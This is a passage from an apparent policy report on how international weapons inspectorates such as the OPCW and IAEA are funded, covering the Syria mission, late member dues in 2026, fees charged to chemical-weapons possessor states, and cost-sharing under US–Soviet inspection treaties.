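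The work grew suddenly when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities agreed to cooperate, and the OPCW wanted to visit 27 declared sites and more than 100 others that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. The table shows funding and visits from the OPCW's monthly reports. The totals include both cash received and pledges, and the gaps are the OPCW's estimates of what it still needed.

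| Report | Given or pledged since 2015 | Estimated gap | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | €48.1 million | No figure yet | Director-General in Damascus |
| April 2025 | €48.4 million | No figure yet | Two missions, with visits to five and seven sites |
| June 2025 | €54.4 million | €3.5 million for 2025 and €15.3 million for 2026 | Third mission |
| November 2025 | €58.6 million | None for 2025 and €5.9 million for 2026 | 19 sites so far |
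| May 2026 | €64.3 million | €1.0 million for 2026 and €12.5 million for 2027 | More than 20 sites so far |

The OPCW sent its first teams before most of the new money arrived. Both missions had begun by April, when OPCW (2025) reported that the fund's total had risen by only €0.3 million since the February report. The OPCW could start early because it already had a trust fund, trained staff and a UN agency to help with logistics.

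Raising money for a larger operation took longer. In February the OPCW described the resources it needed, in April it published cost estimates, and on 5 June, six months after Assad fell, it appealed for contributions. That month the OPCW (2025) estimated that it needed €16.7 million for the rest of the year, including the cost of setting up offices in Syria. The trust fund held €1.6 million, and donors had promised another €5.6 million.

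The regular budget helped fill the gap. In June the OPCW expected to find €6.0 million in its 2024–2025 budget without harming other work, but by November it had lowered that estimate to €3.8 million. By then it had enough money for its 2025 activities (OPCW, 2025). In October it had begun its longest continuous presence in Syria, according to Arab News' *Secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes complicate removal of Assad-era chemical weapons*.

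Slow pledges probably delayed this longer presence, but money was not the only obstacle. In November 2025 the OPCW expected to carry over €7.5 million into 2026 because it had more than it could use that year. Some sites are also dangerous to enter. The HALO Trust, a mine-clearing charity, told the Security Council that OPCW teams needed safe access before they could assess chemical remnants, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). A week later, OPCW staff left Syria because security was worsening, and they did not resume inspections until it improved.

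Delays of any kind can harm verification. Syria is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that it had reported to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) does not link the loss to a lack of money. The same report describes a May 2026 mission that found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Inspectors could still miss finds like these if they arrived late.

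The OPCW also has to keep raising money. Germany signed an agreement for €2 million in December 2025 (German Federal Foreign Office, *Germany supports OPCW with voluntary contribution*) and pledged another €1.4 million less than a year later (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*).

Other contributions in late 2026 were smaller. Britain gave €585,000 (Ali, 2026, *UK provides €585,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*), Denmark over €800,000 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Denmark contributes over €800,000 to OPCW missions in Syria*), and Spain €300,000 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). With Germany's latest contribution, these total about €3.1 million, a quarter of the gap for 2027. Even a full trust fund might not have kept the work going, because unpaid US dues to the regular budget also threatened to interrupt it.

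### Which arrangement worked best?

Iraq's oil provided by far the most money, but it took more than five years to arrive. Donors covered the first year of the Iran deal within a year of its signing, and the OPCW's 2025 costs in Syria within six months of the appeal. Neither mission had secure funding for long. The IAEA came closest to secure funding by moving part of the Iran work into the regular budget, but this left less money for other safeguards.

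| | Iraq, oil revenue | Iran, 2015 deal | Syria after Assad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payer | Iraq | Donors, then donors and all IAEA members | Donors |
| Size | Up to $84.2 million a year at the 1998 limit | About €9.2 million a year | About €16.8 million needed for 2026 |
| Main risk | Iraq refuses to sell oil, or sanctions end | Donors lose interest, or other safeguards suffer | Donors do not renew their support |

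The figure for Syria adds the €15.8 million that the OPCW had or expected for 2026 to the €1.0 million it still needed.

The regular budget is better for independence because all members pay, including the inspected state and its allies. By May 2026, 34 countries and the EU had signed agreements to contribute to the Syria fund, but Russia, Assad's main ally, had not. The fund pays for investigations to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, so Assad's allies could portray the investigators as working for his opponents. That does not make the findings wrong, but wider funding would make the accusation harder to sustain.

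Oil revenue protected UNMOVIC from individual donors but tied it closely to the Security Council. A permanent member could block a new scheme of this kind, so it would be of little use for inspecting a permanent member or one of its close allies.

A standing emergency reserve, financed by assessed contributions, could pay for the first months of a mission while governments decide who will pay for the rest. The €16.7 million that the OPCW sought in June 2025 is about a fifth of its annual budget. For a reserve of that size, the United States would owe a one-off €3.7 million at its 22% share. The reserve would be most useful for renting offices, buying protective equipment and hiring people before pledged money arrives. There would still need to be a rule for refilling it after each mission, or the next emergency would begin with another appeal to donors.

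## Late and withheld payments

In 2026 the IAEA, the OPCW and the United Nations each warned that they were running out of cash. Governments had approved all three budgets, but some of the largest members had not paid their share.

### Four kinds of unpaid bill

If a government pays in November a contribution that was due in January, the inspectorate has to find other cash to cover the ten-month gap, even though its year-end accounts will show the contribution as paid in full.

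A government that hasn't paid by 31 December still owes the money, in addition to the next year's bill. The CTBTO ended 2025 with about 16% of that year's assessed contributions uncollected. Assuming those contributions equalled its annual budget of $139.3 million, about $22 million was unpaid, not counting debts from earlier years.

Some governments can pay but withhold the money to force a reform or to protest. Others cannot pay because they are poor, at war or cut off from the banking system. Iran lost its UN vote in January 2022 while American sanctions were blocking its transfers. It recovered the vote that month after South Korea paid the debt with Iranian money frozen in Korean banks.

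Late and withheld payments look the same in an inspectorate's accounts until the money arrives. The difference shows in what the government says and whether it is paying its other bills. A reserve can cover a delay of a few months and a payment plan can help a poor country, but neither does much about a rich government that has decided not to pay. Inspected states can also be late with the separate charges they owe for chemical weapons inspections.

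### How long the cash lasts

Suppose that an inspectorate has no reserve, spends the same amount every month, and receives part of its dues on 1 January and the rest not at all. Then:

months of cash = 12 × share of dues that arrives

If 45% of the dues are missing, the money lasts 12 × 0.55 = 6.6 months, until about 18 July. The IAEA comes close to this when the United States and China both delay payment, since together they owe 44% of the assessed contributions for 2026, about €194 million.

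The IAEA's Working Capital Fund of €15.2 million adds only 0.4 months, because the agency spends about €36.8 million a month.

| Who has not paid | Share missing | Cash lasts without the fund | Cash lasts with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| China only | 19.2% | 9.7 months | 10.1 months, to early November |
| United States only | 25% | 9.0 months | 9.4 months, to mid-October |
| Both, roughly | 45% | 6.6 months | 7.0 months, to the end of July |

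The agency can therefore just about live with one large member that pays in the autumn. With two, it runs out in the summer.

The model assumes that members pay on 1 January, but many pay later. If the same 55% arrived evenly over the year, the agency would be about €16.5 million short every month and would empty the fund in 28 days. Managers who see the shortage coming will slow their spending, which the model leaves out, but there is little they can cut. In its 2025 budget, which was the same size, the IAEA set aside €323.3 million for staff, €17.5 million for travel and €18.9 million for equipment and software. Cancelling all travel and all such purchases for the second half of the year would save about €18 million, enough for another 15 days, but inspectors would be unable to fly to inspections.

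Ordinary efficiency does not solve the problem either. While preparing its budget for 2022 and 2023, the agency had found lasting savings of €10.7 million a year, mostly in staffing and travel, which is enough to cover nine days of spending.

To keep the agency running until 1 October with 45% of its dues unpaid, the reserve would need to hold about €87 million, almost six times its present size. To last until the end of October, it would need about €124 million. Members would have to pay for the increase, and under the usual scale the United States would have to pay a quarter of it.

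### Why American payments come late

The US government's financial year runs from 1 October to 30 September, while dues to the IAEA and the OPCW are payable at the start of the calendar year. Since the early 1980s the United States has usually paid each year's dues to international organisations from the budget for the financial year that begins that October. A bill due in January 2026 therefore waits for money that Congress provides for the financial year starting in October 2026. If Congress has not passed its spending laws by 1 October, which is common, the payment can be delayed further.

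The change gave Washington a one-time saving by pushing a year's payment into the next budget. To reverse it, Congress would have to pay for two calendar years out of one financial year, which at 2026 rates would cost an additional €110 million or so for the IAEA and €17.6 million for the OPCW. No administration would gain much at home by doing this, and the practice has continued through several that were friendly to both agencies.

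An inspectorate can plan around a large payment that comes every October, but it has more trouble when the date moves or a second large member starts to pay late. China's financial year is the calendar year and its legislature approves the budget in March, which can explain a delay until spring but not until autumn. Carlson and Tilemann, who write for a network of former officials and diplomats in Asia and the Pacific, say both countries have increasingly failed to pay the IAEA on time. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time. Japan's dues alone cover about 24 days of the agency's spending.

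### Losing the vote

Under Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute, a member loses its vote if its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the preceding two years. The General Conference can make an exception if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented it from paying. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same rule. Carlson and Tilemann call the loss of the vote the only sanction against non-payment at the IAEA, and they think it has been enough so far to prevent prolonged default.

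The rule that a member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues does not stop governments from paying late. A government that always pays one year behind never loses its vote, and one that has lost it can regain it by paying part of the debt. In practice the rule limits how much a member may owe, and for a large member the limit is very high. At 2026 rates the United States could owe the IAEA almost €220 million before losing its vote. That is half of the annual regular budget and more than 14 times the Working Capital Fund, so the agency would run out of cash long before the sanction applied. At the OPCW, two years of US dues come to €35 million, or about 42% of the budget.

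Small members can lose their vote over much smaller debts. At 2026 rates, Burundi would lose its vote if it owed roughly €8,400, which the agency spends in about ten minutes.

Losing a vote also matters less to a large contributor. The United States has one vote among 180 in the General Conference, and its influence over the agency rests more on its money, laboratories and diplomats. A government that withholds €110 million to get its way gains more influence than it risks losing with its vote. A tougher rule, such as suspension after six months, would put more pressure on governments to pay, but the large contributors would have to agree to it. It might also lead a government that already doubts the value of an inspectorate to leave, which would end its obligation to pay.

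### The IAEA in 2023 and 2026

The IAEA had occasional cash shortages before 2023. In the foreword to the agency's 2025 budget, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the problem became "far more acute than ever before" in 2023 because members took longer to pay. He said the shortage had created uncertainty in planning and carrying out both the regular programme and technical cooperation, but he did not cite any cancelled inspections. In 2023, member states had also approved extra money to offset part of the rise in prices, so the agency was running out of cash even as its budget grew.

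In June 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), a statement to the same Board meeting.

The number of members that had not paid is a poor guide to the size of the shortfall, because the 120 members with the smallest bills together owe only about 2% of the total, enough to fund the agency for one week. The mid-August date is a better guide. If the agency spent at an even rate and used up the Working Capital Fund, it would need about 59% of its dues to last until then. The missing 41% is only slightly less than the American and Chinese shares combined. This is a rough check, since the agency may have begun the year with cash in hand or been counting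 on payments still to come, but it is consistent with the complaint that two members were the main cause.

The agency did not shut down in mid-August. Carlson and Tilemann, writing on 9 September, describe the crisis as "ongoing" but report that inspections were continuing at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant and that members were about to meet in Vienna as usual. Either enough money had come in or the agency had stretched what it had, and probably both. Their estimate that the two countries' dues total roughly $250 million looks somewhat high, as the agency's own scale implies about $213 million at the exchange rate Deutsch used in November 2026.

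Grossi's warning was therefore a fair description of the agency's bank balance but a poor forecast, as such warnings often are. A director general has to tell members when the money will run out while they still have time to pay. If they pay, the warning looks exaggerated afterwards, and members take the next one less seriously.

### The OPCW in 2026

In November 2025, the OPCW's member states noted how much the organisation was relying on its Working Capital Fund to cover cash shortages, and urged the staff and one another to draw on it less, according to a decision published by the OPCW.

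In October 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had paid only about a fifth of its OPCW dues for the year. Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the article, gives the American bill as about $90 million, of which the United States had withheld tens of millions. That figure cannot be right for one year's dues, because the OPCW's whole budget is about $91 million and its scale of assessments puts the American bill at €17.6 million, or about $19 million. If the United States had paid a fifth of that amount, it still owed about €14.1 million.

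Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, said then that the organisation might have to wind down core activities, including its work in Syria and other technical assistance. On Friday 20 November, Deutsch reports, she wrote to her staff that the problem had become particularly acute in recent weeks because the "largest payer" had not paid in full. The following Monday she told the annual conference of member states that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". Member states had not paid about €20 million in contributions for 2026. The American debt would account for some 70% of that, leaving about €6 million owed by other governments.

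The simple cash model fits this case well. The OPCW planned to spend €82.9 million in 2026, or €6.9 million a month. It had received about €60 million in dues and expected €2.9 million from other sources. Together, these would cover spending until early October. A full Working Capital Fund of €8 million to €9 million would extend that to about mid-November.

Reports of what Dallafior ordered on 23 November differ. According to РИА Новости, she had already told every unit of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December to assess the situation and revise the plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that she warned operations might stop from 1 January if the money did not come. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) dates this possible stop to 1 December instead, which makes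 little sense if she had already ordered a pause from that day. Most likely, the December pause was certain and she was warning of a longer stop from January.

An organisation in this position could run short of cash in January, when salaries fall due immediately, the reserve is empty, and the new year's contributions have only just become payable. No further American payment appears to have been announced by early December.

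The pause itself saves very little. In 2024 the OPCW expected to spend €3.29 million in direct costs on all its industry inspections, or about €270,000 a month. Cancelling all of them for December would recover less than 2% of the missing €20 million, and the organisation would still pay its Inspectorate staff, at about €1.4 million a month in the 2024 budget. It can save more by postponing meetings, training and purchases, and by not signing contracts for 2027 it may not be able to honour, which is probably the main use of the pause.

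### The same problem at the United Nations

The same two members, the United States and China, account for 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). Without that share, the UN would have enough cash for seven months under the model.

UN officials expected their money to last slightly longer. Louis (2026), in *'UN risks going broke by August end'*, reported at the start of July that it might run out by the end of August, even though the General Assembly had just provided some relief by changing a funding procedure. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) welcomed the change as an important step and, in its title, blamed both countries for the crisis.

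In September the United States paid the UN $725 million, about 47 times what it still seems to have owed the OPCW for 2026. A lack of money therefore does not explain why the United States had not paid the OPCW what it owed.

The organisations' warnings were more dramatic than the effects so far:

| Case | Confirmed | Threatened |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2023 | Uncertainty over what work the agency could plan and deliver | Regular and technical cooperation programmes |
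| IAEA, 2026 | Inspections still under way in September, with the cash crisis unresolved | End of operations in mid-August; failure to meet legal obligations |
| OPCW, 2026 | Order to pause operational activities in December | Longer stop from January; halt to destruction work in Syria |
| UN, 2026 | Change in funding procedure | No cash by the end of August |

Late payments also disrupt planning in ways that are harder to list. Carlson and Tilemann mention the cost of rescheduling work, and an inspectorate that does not know in August whether it can pay for an October trip will hesitate to book it.

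### Washington's reasons and the replies

The State Department told *The Washington Post* that it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can use American taxpayers' money responsibly. It said it supports the organisation's mission but wants the OPCW to use its budget as effectively and efficiently as possible.

The argument for withholding dues is reasonable. The United States pays more than a fifth of the OPCW's assessed contributions but has only one vote. If it thinks the organisation wastes money but it cannot persuade the other members, withholding its dues is one of the few ways to make them listen. Congress also has a duty to ask what American money buys.

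But the statement identifies no specific waste and sets no condition that the OPCW could meet in order to be paid. The time to dispute the budget was before member states approved it in November 2025, after which the contribution was a legal debt. If every government paid only once it judged the OPCW efficient enough, the approved budget would have little force. The shortage also makes the OPCW less efficient, because during the pause its members are paying inspectors who mostly cannot do their work.

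Some of the criticism comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington. In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, written for the foundation, Stricker (2026) points out that the State Department itself had identified the two agencies concerned as directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability".

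Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, objects that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons just as the new Syrian government has made important progress in clearing up what Assad left behind. Dallafior had gone to Damascus in mid-October to mark that progress, and in July the OPCW's Executive Council had restored Syria's rights in the organisation. A one-month pause may do little harm in Syria, where poor security has interrupted the work before, but a long one could leave munitions at sites inspectors already know about.

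Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour" that risks undue influence over the agency's programmes. They give no example of a programme that changed because of the delays, and they do not accuse either government of trying to alter a finding about a particular country. Their charge is harder to prove against China because they do not quote it as demanding anything, and withholding without a demand is difficult to distinguish from lateness. Even without a demand, a delay can still create influence, because staff waiting for a large payment have a reason to avoid annoying the government that owes it.

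### Has withholding won reforms?

Withholding payments has twice won concessions at the UN. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that would limit the American share of UN budgets to 20%, instead of the 25% then due, until large contributors received votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly never granted that, but in December 1986 it adopted a procedure under which a committee tries to agree on the outline of the budget by consensus. This gave the United States something close to a veto at that stage.

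The second success was the cut in the ceiling on any one state's share from 25% to 22% in 2000, which followed conditions Congress had set for paying off American debts. The lower ceiling still benefits the United States at the OPCW too. A 25% share would raise its 2026 bill there by €2.4 million, to about €20.0 million.

In both cases Congress asked for a specific change that other governments could grant, and in 2000 it offered to settle old debts in return. Neither reform reduced the UN's running costs. The lower ceiling shifted part of the United States' share to other members, and the United States has continued to pay late.

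The disputes at the inspectorates have produced nothing comparable. OPCW member states approved a 2027 budget €0.9 million smaller than the 2026 one, but they did so in November 2025, before the United States fell behind on its 2026 dues. The IAEA's budget freeze for 2026 and 2027 followed the cash shortage of 2023, but large contributors had been pressing for such limits for four decades and secured this one through ordinary budget negotiations. A government that wants an inspectorate to spend less can usually get its way in those negotiations, without leaving the inspectors short of cash.

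## Charging the inspected state for chemical weapons inspections

A government that owns chemical weapons has to pay for the inspections that verify their destruction. In the OPCW's early years, this rule increased the OPCW's reliance on its largest contributor, the United States, because the United States also had the second-largest stockpile, after Russia's. In principle, the rule means the OPCW does not have to rely on its largest contributors for these inspections.

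Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V applies the same rule to factories that once made chemical weapons.

Routine inspections of the chemical industry come under Article VI, and all members share their cost through the regular budget. This makes sense because most chemical companies have never made a weapon. Also, because governments tell the OPCW which plants they have, a fee for each inspection would reward them for leaving some out.

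### Calculating the bill

Governments argued until late 1998 about which inspection costs a state with chemical weapons (a "possessor state") had to cover, especially inspectors' salaries. Kelle (2007), in *From Paper to Reality*, traces the dispute to 1988, when the Soviet negotiator distinguished administrative expenses, including personnel, from the operational expenses of inspecting a particular country. If only operational expenses counted, a possessor state would pay for inspectors' travel but not their salaries. Members reached a provisional compromise in May 1997, before Russia had joined. They agreed on temporary wording for 1998, but some feared that Russia would read it as excluding salaries.

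The OPCW's *Costs of Verification under Articles IV and V* (1998) settled the matter. Possessor states would pay towards salaries, at a daily rate of:

average annual base salary ÷ 365

The average is for a typical team of one leader, five inspectors and one assistant. Base salary includes an adjustment for the local cost of living but excludes benefits such as medical insurance and education grants, which the OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997) lists separately.

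Suppose that seven inspectors spend five days at a weapons store and that their average base salary is €73,000 (an illustrative figure). Their time on site comes to 35 inspector-days. The 1998 decision adds ten more, because two people spend three days planning the inspection and two people spend two days writing the report. The salary charge is:

45 × (€73,000 ÷ 365) = €9,000

Some members wanted to divide by the number of working days in a year instead of 365. Using 220 working days would have raised the charge to about €14,900. According to Kelle, the larger possessor states would not accept this.

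Salaries made up about two-thirds of the reimbursements the OPCW expected in 2000, so the whole bill in this example might be around €13,500, including expenses such as travel and daily allowances.

The formula also leaves out the time inspectors spend waiting, training or travelling to other work. In 2023 the OPCW's Inspectorate had 147 posts, not all held by inspectors, and carried out 5,908 inspector-days, or about 40 per post. At one 365th of a salary per day, the OPCW would have recovered only about 11% of its inspectors' base pay even if it had been able to charge for every inspection. Possessor states paid only for the days they used, so all members shared the cost of keeping inspectors available.

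### From invoice to payment

After an inspection, the OPCW has to collect receipts and prepare an invoice, which could take months. In January 2001 it had not yet billed possessor states for the second half of 2000 because it was still waiting for receipts. Some of its invoices were also wrong, and governments withheld payment until it corrected them, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002).

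Under the OPCW's financial regulations (2017), a state has 90 days to pay an inspection invoice, compared with 30 days for its dues. The OPCW credits each payment to the invoice the state names, so a government can dispute one bill and pay the others.

In the early years, the United States and Russia often took several years to reimburse the OPCW for inspections it had already paid for. Both had trouble deciding which part of the government should pay and getting the money approved, problems that had little to do with the inspections themselves.

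According to Kelle's *Implementation on a Low Flame* (2001), eleven states owed or had paid charges for chemical weapons inspections by the spring of 2001. China, France, Iran, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had paid in full. India and the United States had paid part of what they owed, while Russia, Yugoslavia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina had paid nothing. War and sanctions may explain why Yugoslavia and Bosnia had not paid, but the United States and Russia together owed more than 80% of the unpaid total.

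### The crisis of 2001 and 2002

The OPCW's first budget, for the last eight months of 1997, included no expected reimbursements. Members' dues financed all of it apart from a little interest. Later budgets subtracted expected reimbursements before calculating dues, so an optimistic forecast lowered what every member owed.

For 2000, the OPCW's staff forecast that inspected states would reimburse 12.1 million Dutch guilders (€5.5 million). Government delegates raised the figure to 17.9 million guilders (€8.1 million) but left planned spending unchanged, as Director-General José Bustani reminded them in a briefing published by the OPCW (2001). The change left the budget 5.8 million guilders short before the year began.

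GAO compared the forecasts with the bills the OPCW issued and the cash it received. The amounts are in millions of 2001 dollars.

| Year | Expected in the budget | Billed | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 8.17 | 5.90 | 0.23 |
| 1999 | 6.59 | 3.34 | 4.15 |
| 2000 | 5.12 | 3.31 | 4.48 |
| 2001 | 3.58 | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| Total | 23.46 | 15.12 | 12.08 |

Over these years the OPCW received $11.4 million less than it had budgeted. Of that, $3.0 million was unpaid invoices and $8.3 million was money it had expected to bill but had not. Some of those invoices were late, but possessor states were also destroying their weapons more slowly than planned. The US State Department estimated that their combined plans overstated destruction by 30% or more. The actual shortfall was probably larger, since GAO's figure for 2000 seems to match the staff's forecast rather than the higher one that delegates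 adopted.

Slower destruction meant fewer inspections but saved the OPCW little money. About two-thirds of the expected reimbursements were for inspectors' salaries, which the OPCW had to pay whether or not the inspectors travelled.

By January 2001 the OPCW had a little over 20 million guilders (about €9 million) in the bank, enough for less than two months of spending. Possessor states owed it 17.5 million guilders (€7.9 million) for inspections since 1997. Bustani warned that without new payments the cash would run out by mid-March. He froze most recruitment and cut industry inspections from four a week to two.

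He also stopped reimbursing governments for their expenses during industry inspections. The host country arranges the inspectors' transport, lodging and meals, and the OPCW pays it back, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. Some of the countries that now had to wait for this money had presumably never owned chemical weapons.

Late reimbursements were a secondary cause of the crisis. The approved budget for 2001 was €60.3 million, and Bustani expected costs to exceed it by at least €6 million. He blamed pay increases, exchange rates and an unrealistic assumption about how many posts would stay vacant. Late reimbursements could widen the gap to about €9 million, or 15% of the budget, and would then account for roughly a third of the gap.

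The OPCW carried out 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001:

| Type of inspection | Planned | Carried out | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | 132 | 75 | 57 (43%) |
| Weapons and former weapons plants | 161 | 125 | 36 (22%) |
| Total | 293 | 200 | 93 (32%) |

GAO attributes the shortfall in inspections to the budget problems, but delays at destruction plants probably explain some of the missed weapons inspections. The figure for industry inspections is better evidence of the budget problems' effect. When money was short, the OPCW cut industry inspections because no one reimbursed it for them. Late payments by states with chemical weapons therefore helped reduce inspections of ordinary chemical companies.

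The British ambassador and representatives of other large contributors went to see Bustani in February 2001 to express their concern about the cuts, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament. In May, members did not agree to the supplementary budget he wanted. Instead, they let the OPCW keep its 1999 surplus, use the interest from two special accounts and draw on its Working Capital Fund if cash ran short again.

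These measures did not end the shortage. By June 2002 the OPCW had carried out only 90 of the 264 inspections planned for that year. Possessor states still owed it more than $2 million, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. In December the United States made a voluntary contribution of $2 million, the Acronym Institute reports. This was more than the American debt in June, but it was for activities the United States had agreed to, whereas the OPCW could have used payment of the debt for its ordinary budget.

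The OPCW's staff began to reduce their forecasts of inspection income by 30%. Bustani had proposed a more thorough solution, in which members would finance the whole budget through their dues and get refunds when possessor states paid. The possessor states would still bear the cost, but the other members, rather than the inspectorate, would have to wait for the money. For 2001 this would have raised dues by almost €4 million in total, including about €0.9 million for a member with a 22% share.

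Members do not seem to have adopted the proposal, at least not permanently, because the 2017 regulations still subtract expected reimbursements from dues. Late payments could also become a surplus that the OPCW was supposed to return to its members. When it prepared its 2003 budget, it had to ask permission to spend reimbursements that had arrived late in 2001, according to the Acronym Institute.

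### Income after the stockpiles were gone

In 2001, reimbursements from inspected states were supposed to cover almost 7% of the OPCW's budget. José Bustani, then Director-General, expected this share to rise to about 15% once Russia began destroying its weapons on a large scale. By 2026, expected reimbursements had fallen to 0.3% of the budget, too little to have contributed much to that year's cash shortage.

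The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The 2,572 inspector-days at its destruction plants that year cost about €13.6 million, based on the OPCW's average cost per inspector-day. The 1998 formula would have brought in only about €0.8 million for salaries, based on the 2024 staff cost of €111,000 per post. The end of destruction therefore freed inspectors' time worth far more than the income the OPCW lost.

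Some chargeable work continued after July. The Blue Grass plant in Kentucky still had to dispose of rocket parts, and the OPCW continued to verify their disposal.

When income from possessor states falls, other members have to make up the difference unless the OPCW also cuts its spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists changes in the cost of chemical weapons inspections as one reason the US contribution varies from year to year.

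### Accusations and abandoned weapons

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice. All members pay for it through the regular budget, but under *Article IX* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the Executive Council must consider charging the accuser if it finds that the request was abusive. The Council can also stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

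If the accused country had to pay for a challenge inspection, its rivals could impose costs on it by making accusations. Always charging the accuser would discourage poor countries from raising real concerns. A rule that the accuser may be charged for an abusive request is a reasonable compromise, though it is hard to know how well it would work. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2023.

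Different rules apply when one country has abandoned chemical weapons in another. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, both countries have a full legal duty to destroy the weapons, but the country that abandoned them must pay for the destruction, while the host only has to cooperate. FAS's *Part IV(B). Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, a copy of the treaty's detailed rules, also applies Article IV to the destruction, which suggests that the abandoning country pays for verification too. If nobody can identify that country, or it has not joined the treaty, the host may ask the OPCW and other members for help.

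The main case is the weapons Japan left in China. By the end of 2023, the two countries had destroyed 88,155 of the 115,741 items China had declared. The OPCW spent 236 inspector-days on abandoned weapons that year, less than a tenth of the time it spent at the American destruction plants. These inspections are probably the main source of the remaining reimbursements.

Syria could become another source of income, because Article IV also covers weapons that a government finds after its first declaration. But donors are paying for most of the OPCW's work there. The new government inherited the weapons from Assad and has a ruined country to rebuild, so billing it in full would probably raise little money. The Executive Council can waive the charge, which is useful in such cases.

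### Should the inspected state pay?

The IAEA does not normally charge for inspections. Under its standard safeguards agreement with members that have no nuclear weapons, the country and the agency each bear their own costs. The agency repays a country only for extraordinary expenses that the agency requested and agreed in advance to cover. It therefore doesn't have to send invoices after most inspections or rely on forecasts of weapons destruction that may be wrong. But when a country builds a large nuclear plant, the other members pay most of the cost of inspecting it.

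Charging the state that owns chemical weapons for their inspection is fairer than dividing the cost among all OPCW members. Only eight of the 193 members have declared stockpiles. If all members had shared the cost, Russia would have paid far less than its own inspections cost, because dues depend on national income, not stockpile size.

A charge might also give the owner a reason to destroy its weapons quickly, but it seems to have had little effect. The original deadline for destroying all stockpiles was April 2007, and members extended it to April 2012 for Russia and the United States. The United States finished 11 years after the extended deadline. The charge was probably too small to speed up the work, since Kelle calls the disputed sums almost negligible compared with the overall effort of destroying the weapons.

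For the same reason, the charge gave possessor states little incentive to resist inspections, but they did try to make verification cheaper. The 1998 decision allowed monitoring instruments to replace some inspection work, provided that verification remained effective. Article IV also lets the OPCW carry out fewer inspections where two countries already inspect each other, and all members then share the cost of those that remain. A possessor state would therefore pay only part of the cost of a smaller number of OPCW inspections.

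The OPCW still verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons declared in the two most dangerous categories. The risk would be greater if inspections made up a larger part of the inspected state's costs, or if the state could choose how many to accept.

The inspected state's bill depends on the number of days that inspectors spend on site, but the OPCW has to recruit and pay them in advance. If a destruction plant opens a year late, the inspectorate loses the income and still has to pay most of its costs.

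The strongest objection to charging the inspected state is that it can withhold payment. In June 2002, the United States owed $1.4 million in unpaid invoices, about an eighth of one year's dues. The delay put little pressure on the United States but could do much more harm to the OPCW. Even if unpaid invoices count towards the two-year limit on arrears, the debt was far too small to threaten the US vote.

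Payment in advance would solve most of this problem, both for chemical weapons inspections and for a charge on AI companies. In 2002 the United States considered paying inspectors' salaries before inspections took place. An inspectorate could require every possessor state to deposit a year's expected costs and settle the difference afterwards. The state could still dispute the final bill, but the inspectors would already have the money for their work.

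## When each side pays for its own inspections

When two rivals inspect each other without an international inspectorate, each government pays its own inspectors, but the two governments still have to agree on who covers the other costs of a visit.

The United States and the Soviet Union first inspected each other on a large scale under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and the later New START limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members, eventually 34 countries, fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

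None of the four treaties still binds the United States. START expired in 2009, the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and the United States left Open Skies in 2020. New START took effect in February 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it by five years in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It expired in February 2026.

The sums below are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1990 and 2020, so estimates from 1990 are shown here at about twice their original value. Prices have risen by about another 25% since 2020.

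### Who pays for what

Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting government paid for its inspectors' flight to an agreed airport, called the point of entry, and for the plane's fuel and servicing. After they arrived, the host government provided transport, meals, lodging and medical care at its own expense, and its escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout the visit.

The treaty had a different rule for resident inspectors, who watched the gates of a missile factory year-round. Their own government paid for their stay and for the foundations, building materials and telephone lines that it asked the host to provide.

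The difference makes sense because a host that pays for everything needs some protection against a rival that keeps sending inspectors. The INF Treaty protected hosts by limiting short inspections to 20 a year at first, then 15, and then 10. Resident inspectors stayed continuously, so a quota on visits could not limit their cost.

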